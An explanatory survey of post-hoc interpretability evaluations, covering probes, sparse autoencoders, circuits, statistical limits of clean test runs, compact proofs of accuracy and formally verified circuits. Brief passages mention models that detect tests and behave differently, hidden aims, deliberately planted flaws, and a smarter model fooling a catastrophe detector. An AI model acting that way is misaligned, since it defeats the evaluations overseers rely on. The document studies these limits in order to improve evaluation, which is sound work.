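# Post-hoc interpretability evaluations of neural networks and what they can certify

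## What a post-hoc interpretability evaluation is and what it could certify

In a post-hoc interpretability evaluation, researchers examine how a trained neural network works, without having changed its training. The network may be an image classifier, a medical risk model or a language model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The people who commission an evaluation usually want to know whether the network has a particular property. A hospital may want to know whether a diagnosis rests on diseased tissue or on a mark that one brand of scanner leaves on its images. A developer may want to know whether a language model has an aim that its answers do not show. Researchers still disagree about how much they can establish about such properties by examining a network's internals, and with what chance of error.

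A neural network is a chain of arithmetic. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine the arithmetic, until the outputs fit the training data well. When the network processes an input, each layer computes a new list of numbers, called activations, from the previous list. Anyone who has the weights can record every activation exactly, but it is much harder to find out what the activations stand for because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out, developers decide how a model learns but not what it learns.

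### The main tools

Feature attribution scores each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, by its contribution to the output. Some methods compute how much the output would change if that part were altered very slightly, and others measure how the output changes when the part is removed.

A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that a researcher trains to read one concept from a model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that concept. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this does not show whether the model uses the information.

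Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not require the researcher to name the concept in advance. It is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, which can have millions of entries. Researchers turned to such dictionaries because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. The features have no names, so a person or another language model has to propose a label for each one by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

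A circuit is a part of the network said to carry out a given behaviour. It is drawn as a graph of components or features, with information flowing between them. Researchers test this claim by changing activations and seeing what changes in the model's behaviour. In ablation, they replace chosen activations with fixed values, such as zero or an average. In patching, they use values from another input. Barez and colleagues define two scores for the result. Necessity is the share of the model's performance that is lost when researchers ablate the circuit. For example, if accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, necessity is 0.75. Sufficiency is the share that remains when they ablate everything else.

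Some newer tools describe activations in words. The oldest and simplest, the logit lens, applies the model's final output step to an activation from the middle of the network and lists the words the model would predict if the computation stopped there. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced the natural-language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of language models. One turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$, and the other rebuilds an activation $\hat{h}$ from that text alone. Training minimises the squared distance between $h$ and $\hat{h}$. This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The text is readable because both models are first trained on ordinary text summaries and because a penalty discourages drift from that starting point.

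### Testing behaviour, and building models to be readable

The usual alternative is to test behaviour alone. This needs only black-box access, where the tester sees inputs and outputs, whereas most of the tools above also need white-box access to weights and activations. Behavioural tests need few resources and scale well. Their weakness is that two models can give identical answers through very different computations, one sound and one brittle. Barez and colleagues add that a model may detect a test and behave differently in it.

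This weakness is real but easy to overstate. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) recall a well-known shortcut in models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models often gave the right answer when they saw only one of the two sentences, so they could not have been comparing them. The problem did not show up in ordinary test scores, but removing a sentence and looking at the output was enough to find it, without examining the model's internals. Lee and colleagues hope interpretability can help find such shortcuts without researchers having to guess them first.

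A second alternative is to build the model so that it needs no separate explanation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that this is the only responsible course in medicine and criminal justice, and that explaining opaque models is likely to prolong bad practice. For a long time, the standard objection was that such models would perform worse. Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, tested this with Steerling-8B, a language model of 8 billion parameters that routes its predictions through a layer of labelled concepts. The score of each candidate word is an exact sum of contributions from that layer and a remainder. The concept layer has 4% of the parameters, and the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

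The exact sum gives each concept's contribution to an output, but Madsen and colleagues still have to measure whether a concept's label fits what the concept encodes. Some of the difficulties of post-hoc work therefore remain even with such a layer, and post-hoc work is the only option for existing models that lack one.

### True of the model, and then what?

When people talk about "explaining" a model, they tend to merge two questions: whether the explanation is true of the model and, if it is, what it shows about a property people care about.

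The technical name for the first is faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the example of a clinician checking whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. The clinician needs a faithful explanation, because an unfaithful one could lead them to trust the diagnosis for the wrong reasons. The paper also documents that there are many competing measures of faithfulness and that choosing among them takes substantive judgement.

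Plausibility is a poor guide to whether an explanation is correct. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe a case in which two research groups studied the same model on the same algorithmic task and published seemingly valid accounts of its mechanism that contradict each other. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes a cruder example, in which an NLA's explanation of a rhyming couplet about a rabbit mentions "Wearing my white jacket", a phrase that appears nowhere in the prompt. A reader can catch that error by checking the prompt, but an invented claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch.

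Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, examine what a faithful explanation can establish when scientists use models to learn about nature. Reliability is how well the model's predictions match outcomes in the world, and faithfulness is how well the explanation matches the model. Neither measures whether the model reaches its predictions in the way nature produces the outcomes, so even perfect reliability and faithfulness do not establish a claim about natural mechanisms. Evidence that the two processes match has to come from elsewhere, such as an experiment on the phenomenon itself.

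The same gap exists for claims about the model's own conduct, as an example from Lee and colleagues shows. A model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, which requires it to pick a gender, and it writes the masculine "El doctor". Researchers find a neuron whose activation determines the masculine word. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. On sentences like those, the neuron is active exactly when the person is a doctor, which is also exactly when the person is a man. If the neuron responds to "doctor", the model is inferring gender from profession, which may be a bias that matters, but if it responds to "man", the model is only expressing the person's gender. The neuron drives the Spanish article in either case, so only sentences about a man who isn't a doctor or a doctor who isn't a man, such as a male nurse or a woman doctor,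 can distinguish the two readings.

What a faithful explanation can certify also depends on the property. It is weak evidence of accuracy, since a wrong diagnosis can have a perfectly faithful explanation; accuracy has to be checked against correct answers. These tools are well suited to assessing reliance on a shortcut, because that is a claim about which information the model uses. A hidden aim is harder to establish. Attributing one to a model means claiming how it would act across many situations, including some that nobody has tested, and an explanation of a single output covers very little of that.

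### The parts of a certificate

A certificate is a stated claim about a model together with the evidence for it, the inputs and model version it covers, its chance of error and the assumptions it rests on. For the translation neuron it might read like this:

- Claim: the neuron responds to the person's profession and not to the person's gender.
- Covered inputs: English sentences about one person, drawn at random from a named collection.
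- Model version: one specific set of weights.
- Evidence: the neuron's activation on sentences that separate profession from gender, and the change in the Spanish article when researchers ablate it.
- Chance of error: how often the same procedure would support the claim if it were false.
- Assumptions: that the collection resembles what users submit, and that ablation does not disturb the model in some unrelated way.

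The model version matters because developers keep updating models after release. Barez and colleagues warn that an evaluation then describes an earlier snapshot, and that its guarantees weaken as the weights change. Assumptions also need their own line. Engineers who write safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) keep assumptions separate from findings. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) also separates assumptions from idealisations, which are known to be false but close enough to the truth to be useful. For example, a circuit diagram that leaves out many small contributions is an idealisation.

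Current practice falls well short of this standard even for plain behavioural tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reviewed nine public safety disclosures from AI developers and found only one result for which a reader could learn the exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials.

### Presence and absence

One good example is enough to establish that a model has a particular flaw. The example can be an input on which the model reproducibly misbehaves, or an internal feature shown to drive the misbehaviour. Establishing that the model doesn't have the flaw takes very different evidence, because that is a claim about every input, and a language model accepts far more distinct inputs than anyone could test.

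Kaur quantifies the difference between a reproduced finding and a clean run as evidence that a model can produce some harmful output at all. If the testing procedure raises a false alarm 1% of the time, a reproduced finding multiplies the odds that the model can produce the output by 100. When the output is rare, a clean run barely changes those odds, because a capable model would probably have passed too.

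A clean result can be stronger evidence than an observed failure when the question is how often a model fails. With 520 test prompts, and a choice between a harm rate of 1% and one of 0.5%, Kaur calculates that observing no harms carries about 1.4 times as much evidence as observing a single harm. Failures are common enough at those rates that seeing none is surprising. Below a rate of roughly 0.13%, a single observed harm is the stronger evidence.

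Barez and colleagues list verifying the absence of a capability among the tasks that most need an examination of internals, since behavioural tests can only confirm presence. Examining internals could help, but it is not enough by itself, because an explanation may cover only part of a computation and the capability may lie in the rest. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, so a concept that never appears in the text may still be present in the activations.

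### What 3,000 clean tests allow

Suppose a tester draws $n$ inputs at random from those the model will meet in use, runs them all, and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of that happening is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the limit is about $3/n$. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it to bound the rate of side effects that did not occur in a trial.

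With 3,000 clean tests, the limit on the failure rate is 0.1%. A model that fails at that rate would pass all 3,000 tests about one time in twenty. Over a million uses it would fail about 1,000 times, which is consistent with the certificate because it allows failure rates up to 0.1%. To lower the limit to one in a million, the tester would need about three million clean tests.

The calculation also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If the tester notices only half of them, the limit doubles to 0.2%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a medical methods paper, tells reviewers to check how thoroughly researchers looked for adverse effects whenever a study reports none.

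Independence between tests also matters. Test prompts often come in families of near-paraphrases, and a model that handles one member tends to handle the rest. Under the standard correction Kaur uses, families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each reduce the effective number of tests by a factor of 1.9. As a rough approximation, 3,000 prompts then count as about 1,580 independent ones, and the limit rises to 0.19%.

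No such correction exists for inputs outside the sampled distribution. Imagine a model that fails on every prompt of one kind, where that kind almost never appears in the test set but makes up most of real use. The test comes out clean and the model fails nearly all the time. Kaur's conclusion is that a clean result places no upper limit at all on failures in deployment unless some further assumption links the two distributions. When Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. (Ordinary queries are only part of deployment, so this does not show how far the test prompts lie from real attacks.)

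An interpretability evaluation might do better than counting clean answers, either by proving a limit from an account of how the model works, without sampling, or by separating flawed from sound models sharply. How sharply a test separates them depends on its sensitivity, the share of flawed models that it flags, and its false alarm rate, the share of sound models that it wrongly flags. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%, one clean result divides the odds of a flaw by nine. If flawed models fail once in a thousand prompts and sound ones half as often, Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to match that. If the sensitivity and false alarm rate are both 90%, a clean result provides no evidence about whether the model is flawed.

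Kaur leaves open how much weight to give interpretability findings. Estimating sensitivity requires models known to have the flaw. This is one reason researchers plant flaws and run auditing games, in which an auditor tries to find the planted flaw without knowing what it is. The false alarm rate is harder still to estimate because it requires models that researchers have good reason to consider sound.

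## Proofs of a model's accuracy built from an explanation of how it works

A correct proof of a network's accuracy leaves no chance of error to estimate. The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible input and count the right answers, which is feasible only when there are few enough inputs to list. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed that researchers who understand how a network computes its answers may be able to write a shorter proof, which establishes a lower limit on its accuracy without trying every input.

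Most earlier work on verifying particular networks proved local properties, for example that no tiny change to one photograph alters the label the network assigns it. A compact proof concerns average performance over a distribution of inputs. It also applies to one set of weights, whereas much of statistical learning theory concerns the training procedure.

### A program and an argument

Suppose a model $M$ receives an input $t$ whose correct answer is $l$, and a scoring function $f$ gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model's accuracy on a distribution $D$ is the average score

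$$\bar{s} = \mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim D}\,[f(l, M(t))].$$

The aim is to find a number $b$ and prove that the model's average score $\bar{s}$ is at least $b$. The proof uses a program $C$, which takes the model's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument $Q$, which shows that $C$ never returns more than the true average score, whatever weights it receives. People write $Q$ only once. Running $C$ on the actual weights gives $b$, and the record of that run together with $Q$ is the complete proof. Because $Q$ is short compared with the run, Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

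There are two trivial choices of $C$. A program that always returns zero gives a valid lower bound with almost no computation, because accuracy can't be negative, but the bound is called vacuous because it is the same for a perfect model and a useless one. The exhaustive program returns the exact accuracy but requires an enormous amount of computation. The interesting programs fall between these two and skip computation that an explanation of the model makes unnecessary.

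Skipping work weakens the bound, because $Q$ has to hold for every possible set of weights. If $C$ reads only the weights that the explanation covers, it returns the same number for all models that share those weights, including the least accurate one. For $Q$ to be true, the number can't exceed that model's accuracy. So $C$ must use the worst case for the unexplained part of the model, even if that part is actually harmless. In practice, $C$ usually uses little compute to bound the size of the unexplained part, then takes the worst case within that bound. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal, or worst-case, ablation.

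### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tried this on a deliberately simple task. They trained 151 small transformers (the architecture behind current language models) to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. There are only $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences, so they could run them all and use the exact accuracy, which averaged 0.9992, for comparison.

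Each model has one layer with a single attention head, a component that assigns a weight to each number in the sequence and outputs a weighted average of information about the numbers. The model makes its prediction at the last position. Its arithmetic separates into three paths. One sets the weights, another turns the numbers into scores for possible answers, and the third connects the last number to the output without going through the head.

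In these models, the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it, so 42 receives nearly 12 times the weight of 40. The head then copies whatever it attends to into the output. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only around 0.01% of sequences contain only numbers that small. The direct path and the order of the numbers contribute little. Removing the effect of order on the attention weights hardly changed average accuracy.

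The "cubic" proof relies on the fact that the head computes a weighted average. In the sequence 17, 5, 42, 30, the largest number is 42 and the last is 30. Apart from small effects of order, the combined influence of 17 and 5 on the result is halfway between that of two 17s and that of two 5s. So if the model answers correctly on 17, 17, 42, 30 and on 5, 5, 42, 30, it must also answer correctly on the original sequence.

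The program therefore only has to check sequences made from at most three values: the largest, the last and one other. There are at most $64^3$, or about 262,000, such combinations. This number does not grow with the length of the sequence, whereas an exhaustive check would need about $10^{18}$ sequences if each had ten numbers instead of four. The program assumes the worst possible ordering and counts a sequence as correct only if all of its simplified versions pass. Some sequences that the model gets right fail this stricter test, so the accuracy guaranteed by the cubic proof is lower than the true accuracy.

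| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy, average over 151 models |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | $2^{47}$ | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic, without regrouping shared terms | $2^{21}$ | 0.349 |
| Sub-cubic, with a cruder limit on the direct path | $2^{21}$ | 0.000003 |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than the exhaustive one, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower. Reducing the computation further lowers the proven accuracy much more. The sub-cubic proofs avoid listing even the combinations of three values. They group all numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case in that group. They also compute the worst effect of the direct path once, instead of checking it against each possible largest number.

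These shortcuts lose accuracy when they separate quantities that vary together. Suppose one part of a model adds $y$, a number between 0 and 10, to the score of the right answer, and another part subtracts $y$. The total is always zero. A program that takes the worst case of each part separately gets 0 from the first and −10 from the second, although no single value of $y$ produces both. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving the shared portion into one term before taking the worst case. This raised the guaranteed accuracy from 0.349 to 0.702 with about the same amount of computation.

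They wrote 102 programs in all, 100 of them sub-cubic variants. They measured how much each program leaves unexplained by counting the free parameters still needed to describe the model's behaviour. This count falls from about $2^{30}$ for the exhaustive proof to $2^{14}$ for the cubic and $2^{13}$ for the sub-cubic. Programs that used more of the explanation were generally shorter. Among programs of the same length, the bound was higher for models that the explanation fitted better. Several of the sub-cubic proofs treat attention as depending only on a number's size, and the models for which this was most nearly true had the highest bounds.

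Sampling is better for someone who only wants to know such a model's accuracy. An estimate from 3,000 random sequences would usually fall within about a tenth of a percentage point of the truth, whereas the cubic proof only guarantees 95.3%. But the proof's conclusion has no sampling error, and the proof also tests the explanation. Because $Q$ doesn't depend on the explanation being right, a badly wrong explanation can't produce a high bound from a short program.

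### How small errors compound

The head's attention pattern comes from multiplying several matrices. In the product, the component that depends on a number's size is about 600 times as strong as the next one, so attention depends almost entirely on size. But calculating the full product is one of the compute-intensive steps. A program would need less compute if it simplified the matrices individually before combining them.

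Gross and colleagues tried to prove a model's accuracy from an explanation of how it works, but the bound became vacuous. Each simplification leaves a small error. When it isn't known how the errors combine, the program that computes the bound has to allow for them reinforcing one another. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

If, for example, 10,000 independent errors each add or subtract 0.01, most of them cancel and the total is typically about 1, but the worst case is 100. There may be no short explanation for this cancellation except that the errors are unrelated. Gross and colleagues suspect that this is common in neural networks, and that often the only way to prove that errors stay small is to do all the arithmetic. They regard this as a key obstacle to applying the method elsewhere. Their models had a single layer and no MLP layers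 (multilayer perceptrons, which process each position's activations separately), which make up much of a normal transformer. In a deep network, a proof would have to carry the worst case for each layer into the next.

### Deciding between rival explanations

Compact proofs have so far been most useful for checking whether an explanation is complete. The two contradictory accounts of one mechanism described by Ayonrinde and Jaburi both concern networks trained on the operation of a finite group. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) revisited this task in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, and most of their tests used permutations of five objects. The network receives two permutations and must output the single permutation that has the same effect as applying both. There are 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

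According to one earlier account, such networks represent permutations as matrices and multiply them. According to the other, each neuron responds to whole families of permutations, called cosets, and helps rule out wrong answers. Wu and colleagues found that both accounts were right about individual neurons but vague about how the neurons work together. In their own account, the weights come from a small set of vectors that the permutations only rearrange. A network built exactly this way would treat all inputs alike, so the margin between the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one would be the same for every input, and one run would be enough to find it.

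Their program uses the explanation to build this idealised network and computes its margin. It then computes a limit on how far the real network's outputs can differ from the idealised ones, and counts an input as correct if the margin is larger than that limit. The proof does not assume that the explanation is correct. A wrong explanation produces an idealised network that differs greatly from the real one, which lowers the accuracy that the program can prove.

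Wu and colleagues ran the program on 100 trained networks. It took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.2 seconds for the exhaustive check. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks and guaranteed nothing for roughly half. An equivalent program based on cosets guaranteed nothing for any of them. The networks' average accuracy was 100% under the exhaustive check, so the missing guarantees were due to the explanations, not to poor performance by the networks.

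When the researchers inspected the networks with poor bounds, they found that many departed from the explanation in specific ways, such as by lacking some of the neurons it requires. Among the 55% of networks without these departures, the average bound was 91.7%. The researchers realised that their understanding of some networks was incomplete only after failing to prove something about them.

A high bound is therefore strong evidence for an explanation, but a vacuous one is only weak evidence against it. Wu and colleagues accept that the coset account contains correct observations, and that their program for it may have been more pessimistic than necessary. Translating an informal explanation into a program takes ingenuity, and a bound of zero may only mean that nobody has found a good translation. Still, compact proofs measure how far an explanation compresses the network, which interventions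 on the network do not. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compared compact proofs with clustering, SAEs and circuit analysis, and judged them promising because they take into account many of the qualities of a good explanation.

### Proofs built from a learned dictionary

In all of this work, people had to write a new proof for each kind of model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a way to automate this step with a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that reconstructs activations at many layers at once from a single dictionary of features. In principle, one general procedure could turn any model's crosscoder into a proof about that model.

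The proof proceeds layer by layer. Let $\varepsilon_l$ be a limit on the gap between the real activations at layer $l$ and the crosscoder's reconstruction of them. Then

$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \tau_l,$$

where $K_l$ is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs, and $\tau_l$ is a limit on the new error that arises at that layer. If every layer could double a difference and added 0.1 of its own, the limit would exceed 100 after ten layers. (These values are only illustrative.)

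Much of the new error comes from interactions between features. A neuron in an MLP layer generally responds to several features together differently from the sum of its responses to each one alone. For simplicity, the proof keeps only the strongest feature at each neuron. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature accounted for an average of only 30% of the combined strength of the features at a neuron. Adding a penalty to the crosscoder's training raised this to 80%, while reconstruction error rose by about 20%.

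*Interactions between crosscoder features* reports non-vacuous bounds within a single MLP layer but none for a whole model. The researchers had expected this, since a crosscoder alone lists features without explaining how the network computes one from another. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) bound how closely a dictionary matches the model, not how accurate the model is. They also face a problem of scale, because their verification software cannot yet handle a complete language model.

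### What a proved bound covers

For a typical one of the 151 models, the cubic proof shows that the model with these weights gives the right answer on at least 95% of all sequences of four numbers from 0 to 63, counting every sequence equally. This bound is certain unless there is a mistake in $Q$, the software or the treatment of rounding. If a developer changes the weights, someone has to run $C$ again and may get a much lower bound, but $Q$ still applies because it covers every possible set of weights.

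A bound on average accuracy is weak evidence about rare inputs. A guarantee of 95.3% is compatible with failure on nearly 790,000 of the 16.8 million sequences. Even a far tighter bound would not reveal a deliberately hidden flaw. If someone altered a model so that it failed only on 7, 7, 7, 7, its accuracy would fall by less than one part in ten million. An evaluator would have to suspect this sequence before choosing a distribution that gives it more weight, and it would then be simpler to run the model on it.

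The other restriction is that the scoring function $f$ and the input distribution $D$ both need exact definitions. The method works for any property that can be defined as a scoring function. The largest of four numbers is easy to define, but no one has a function that returns 1 exactly when an answer is honest, or when a model has no hidden aim. A second AI system could judge these properties, but the proof would then be about its verdicts. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* discusses a detector of this kind for catastrophic outputs, and concedes that a model smarter than the detector could find ways to fool it. Defining $D$ is a similar problem, because developers know the distribution of users' requests only through examples, whereas sequences of random numbers have an exact distribution.

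### Estimates in place of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest that it may be necessary to settle for typical-case guarantees instead of worst-case ones. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which helped fund their work, has pursued this approach since before their paper appeared. In 2024, ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* described a way to estimate the accuracy of the same models that find the largest number. The method roughly follows the cubic proof, but where the proof uses the worst case for an error, the method approximates the error's likely size. Its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

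The improvement depends on assuming that parts of the model nobody has mentioned do not work against the explanation. ARC's example is a curve-detecting neuron in an image model. A proof about that neuron's effect has to rule out another neuron that cancels it, while an estimate assumes there is none until someone points one out.

Alignment Research Center also gives an example that shows why estimates are attractive and, with one change, how badly they can fail. Suppose a model's output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds once in a million inputs. If the conditions are independent, a catastrophe happens once in $10^{18}$ inputs. Evaluators could estimate this rate from a few million samples, whereas observing a catastrophe directly would take around $10^{18}$. But if the conditions always occur together, the true rate is one in a million, a trillion times the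 estimate. The estimate fails because it assumes independence, which a proof would have to establish.

Estimates of this kind can be wrong in either direction, with no limit on the error for a particular model. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) grants that an estimator built on such assumptions "could have terrible performance". In response, ARC conjectures that whenever an assumption fails, there is a structural reason that can be added to the explanation. The researcher admits that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case.

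ARC aims for estimates that are accurate on average rather than certain in the worst case. Its central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network has an explanation, no larger than roughly the network itself, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average behaviour at least as well as random sampling does with the same computation. The algorithm must derive its estimate from the network's structure. It may run the network on some inputs, but it can't assume that the remaining inputs resemble them.

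The strongest result so far concerns untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied plain networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Their method estimates a network's average output by approximating the distribution of activations at each layer in turn, starting from the known distribution of the inputs. It tracks means, correlations between neurons and higher-order statistics that describe departures from a normal distribution. They proved that, for networks of fixed depth and sufficient width, the method reaches high accuracy faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the width. In tests with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it was sometimes more than 100 times as efficient as sampling, but with eight layers the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling.

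Such a method could matter most to an evaluator when estimating the probability of rare events. With about the computation needed for 5,695 samples, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical relative error below 30%. Drawing 5,695 samples would almost always produce no such event. However, the reported error is an average over many randomly drawn networks, not a bound for any single one, and a certificate would have to state this.

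Trained networks are harder because training can make particular high-order patterns important, and the method discards most of these. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, with the much harder inductive step not yet done. *Low probability estimation*, a 2025 talk on ARC's earlier work, gives some evidence from small transformers, reporting that methods that used the models' internals beat naive sampling on models of one to four layers.

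Even if the programme succeeds, an outside evaluator would have to take much on trust. The Alignment Research Center expects explanations to be as large as the networks and possibly unreadable, and it doesn't require the algorithm to be able to check that an explanation is true. The guarantee would come from the process that produced the explanation, and would hold on average over the randomness of training. The center also expects to build explanations by observing the network during training, because a finished set of weights could in theory be scrambled so thoroughly that no feasible analysis would reveal its structure. An evaluator who receives only the finished model couldn't build an explanation this way.

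None of these methods comes close to working on current models. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *AlgZoo* released a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters as test cases, because many networks are hard to explain fully even at that size. ARC's executive director writes in *Returning to ARC* that researchers can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a given type of mathematics problem but cannot predict the rate by analysing how the model works. The essay gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

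## Guarantees that an explanation agrees with the model

A compact proof tests an explanation indirectly, through the accuracy bound that the explanation makes possible. Other researchers have tried to guarantee directly that an explanation matches the model. Such a guarantee doesn't depend on how well the model performs.

### Circuits checked by a verifier

Researchers usually test a circuit on a sample of inputs, and the circuit may stop matching the model if one of those inputs changes slightly. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) instead uses a verifier, a program that can prove statements about a network's outputs for every input in a continuous region. The verifier calculates limits on the values each layer can take, given the limits on the layer before. If the limits are too loose to determine whether a statement is true, it splits the problem into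 cases and tries again.

Let $f_G$ be the full model, and let $f_C(z \mid c)$ be the output when only the circuit processes input $z$ normally and every component outside it is fixed at values $c$, here zero. The region $Z$ contains all images that differ from one of a few chosen images by at most $\varepsilon$ in each pixel. The circuit is input-robust, with tolerance $\tau$, if

$$\|f_C(z \mid c) - f_G(z)\| \le \tau \quad \text{for every } z \text{ in } Z.$$

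The second guarantee, patching robustness, concerns the choice of $c$. A component may never take the value zero in practice, and a circuit that works with zeros may fail with other values. So the input $x$ stays fixed, and the components outside the circuit may take any activations that the full model produces on some image in the region. The circuit's output must stay within $\tau$ of $f_G(x)$ for all such activations.

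A verifier normally examines one network, but both guarantees require comparing two. Hadad and colleagues therefore build a larger network that contains the full model and a copy of the circuit. For input robustness, both halves receive the same image, and the verifier tries to prove that their outputs never differ by more than $\tau$. For patching robustness, the circuit's half receives the fixed image and the model's half receives any image in the region. Extra connections copy the activations of the non-circuit components from the model's half into the circuit's half.

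The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and moves from the last layers to the first, removing a component whenever the verifier can prove that what remains still satisfies the guarantee. For comparison, Hadad and colleagues ran the same search with an ordinary test on the images themselves, three per circuit, and then used the verifier to check the resulting circuits over the whole region.

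| Task | Components in the network | $\varepsilon$ | Average size, sampled circuits | Sampled circuits that were robust | Average size, verified circuits | Average time, verified search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 neurons | 0.010 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 0.015 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 0.001 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
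| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 0.005 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the verified circuits are robust because the search accepts only robust circuits. The more informative results are that most of the sampled circuits failed within such small regions, and that one to three extra components were usually enough to prevent this. The sampled search took less than a third of a second on average.

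For the three classifiers, the guarantee covers only the score of the correct class, with a tolerance of 2 points for digits and objects and 5 for traffic signs. The scores of other classes may change freely, so the circuit and the model could still choose different classes. On the digits, Hadad and colleagues also tested a condition closer to what a user would want, that the correct class keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up, and 73% of the sampled circuits met it.

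A larger region makes the guarantee stronger but the circuit less useful. When $\varepsilon$ rose from 0.01 to 0.05 on the digits, none of the sampled circuits was robust, and the verified circuits grew to an average of 28.8 of the 31 neurons, so they explained very little.

The results for patching were similar. Hadad and colleagues searched for circuits while setting the other components to zero or to their average values, and between 33% and 63% of the resulting circuits were robust over the full range of patched values. The verified circuits were about the same size, or smaller on the digits. On CIFAR-10, however, they kept about 66 of the 72 filters, and each search took about 90 minutes. The success rates exclude cases where the verifier ran out of time, 31% of the total on CIFAR-10. The 46% reported there for circuits found with zeros could therefore be anything from 32% to 63% of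 all cases.

Each of these certificates covers only inputs very close to three images, for one small network. The digit network has 10,479 parameters. Verifiers can now handle moderately large image networks, but transformers remain a major challenge.

### Four meanings of "minimal"

The complete network always agrees with itself, so a guarantee of agreement is only interesting if the circuit is small. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of minimality and illustrate them with a network of six nodes that receives two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The symbol $\oplus$ stands for exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The nodes are

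$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0.$$

The network's output is the XOR of the values of all six nodes. Equal values cancel, so $v_2$ cancels $v_3$, $v_4$ cancels $v_5$, and the output is always $x_2$. A circuit is a subset of the nodes, and it agrees with the network if the XOR of its nodes' values is $x_2$ for all four possible inputs.

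| Kind of minimality | Requirement for a circuit that agrees with the network | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one component whose removal breaks the agreement | all six nodes |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No circuit with fewer components agrees | $v_1$ |

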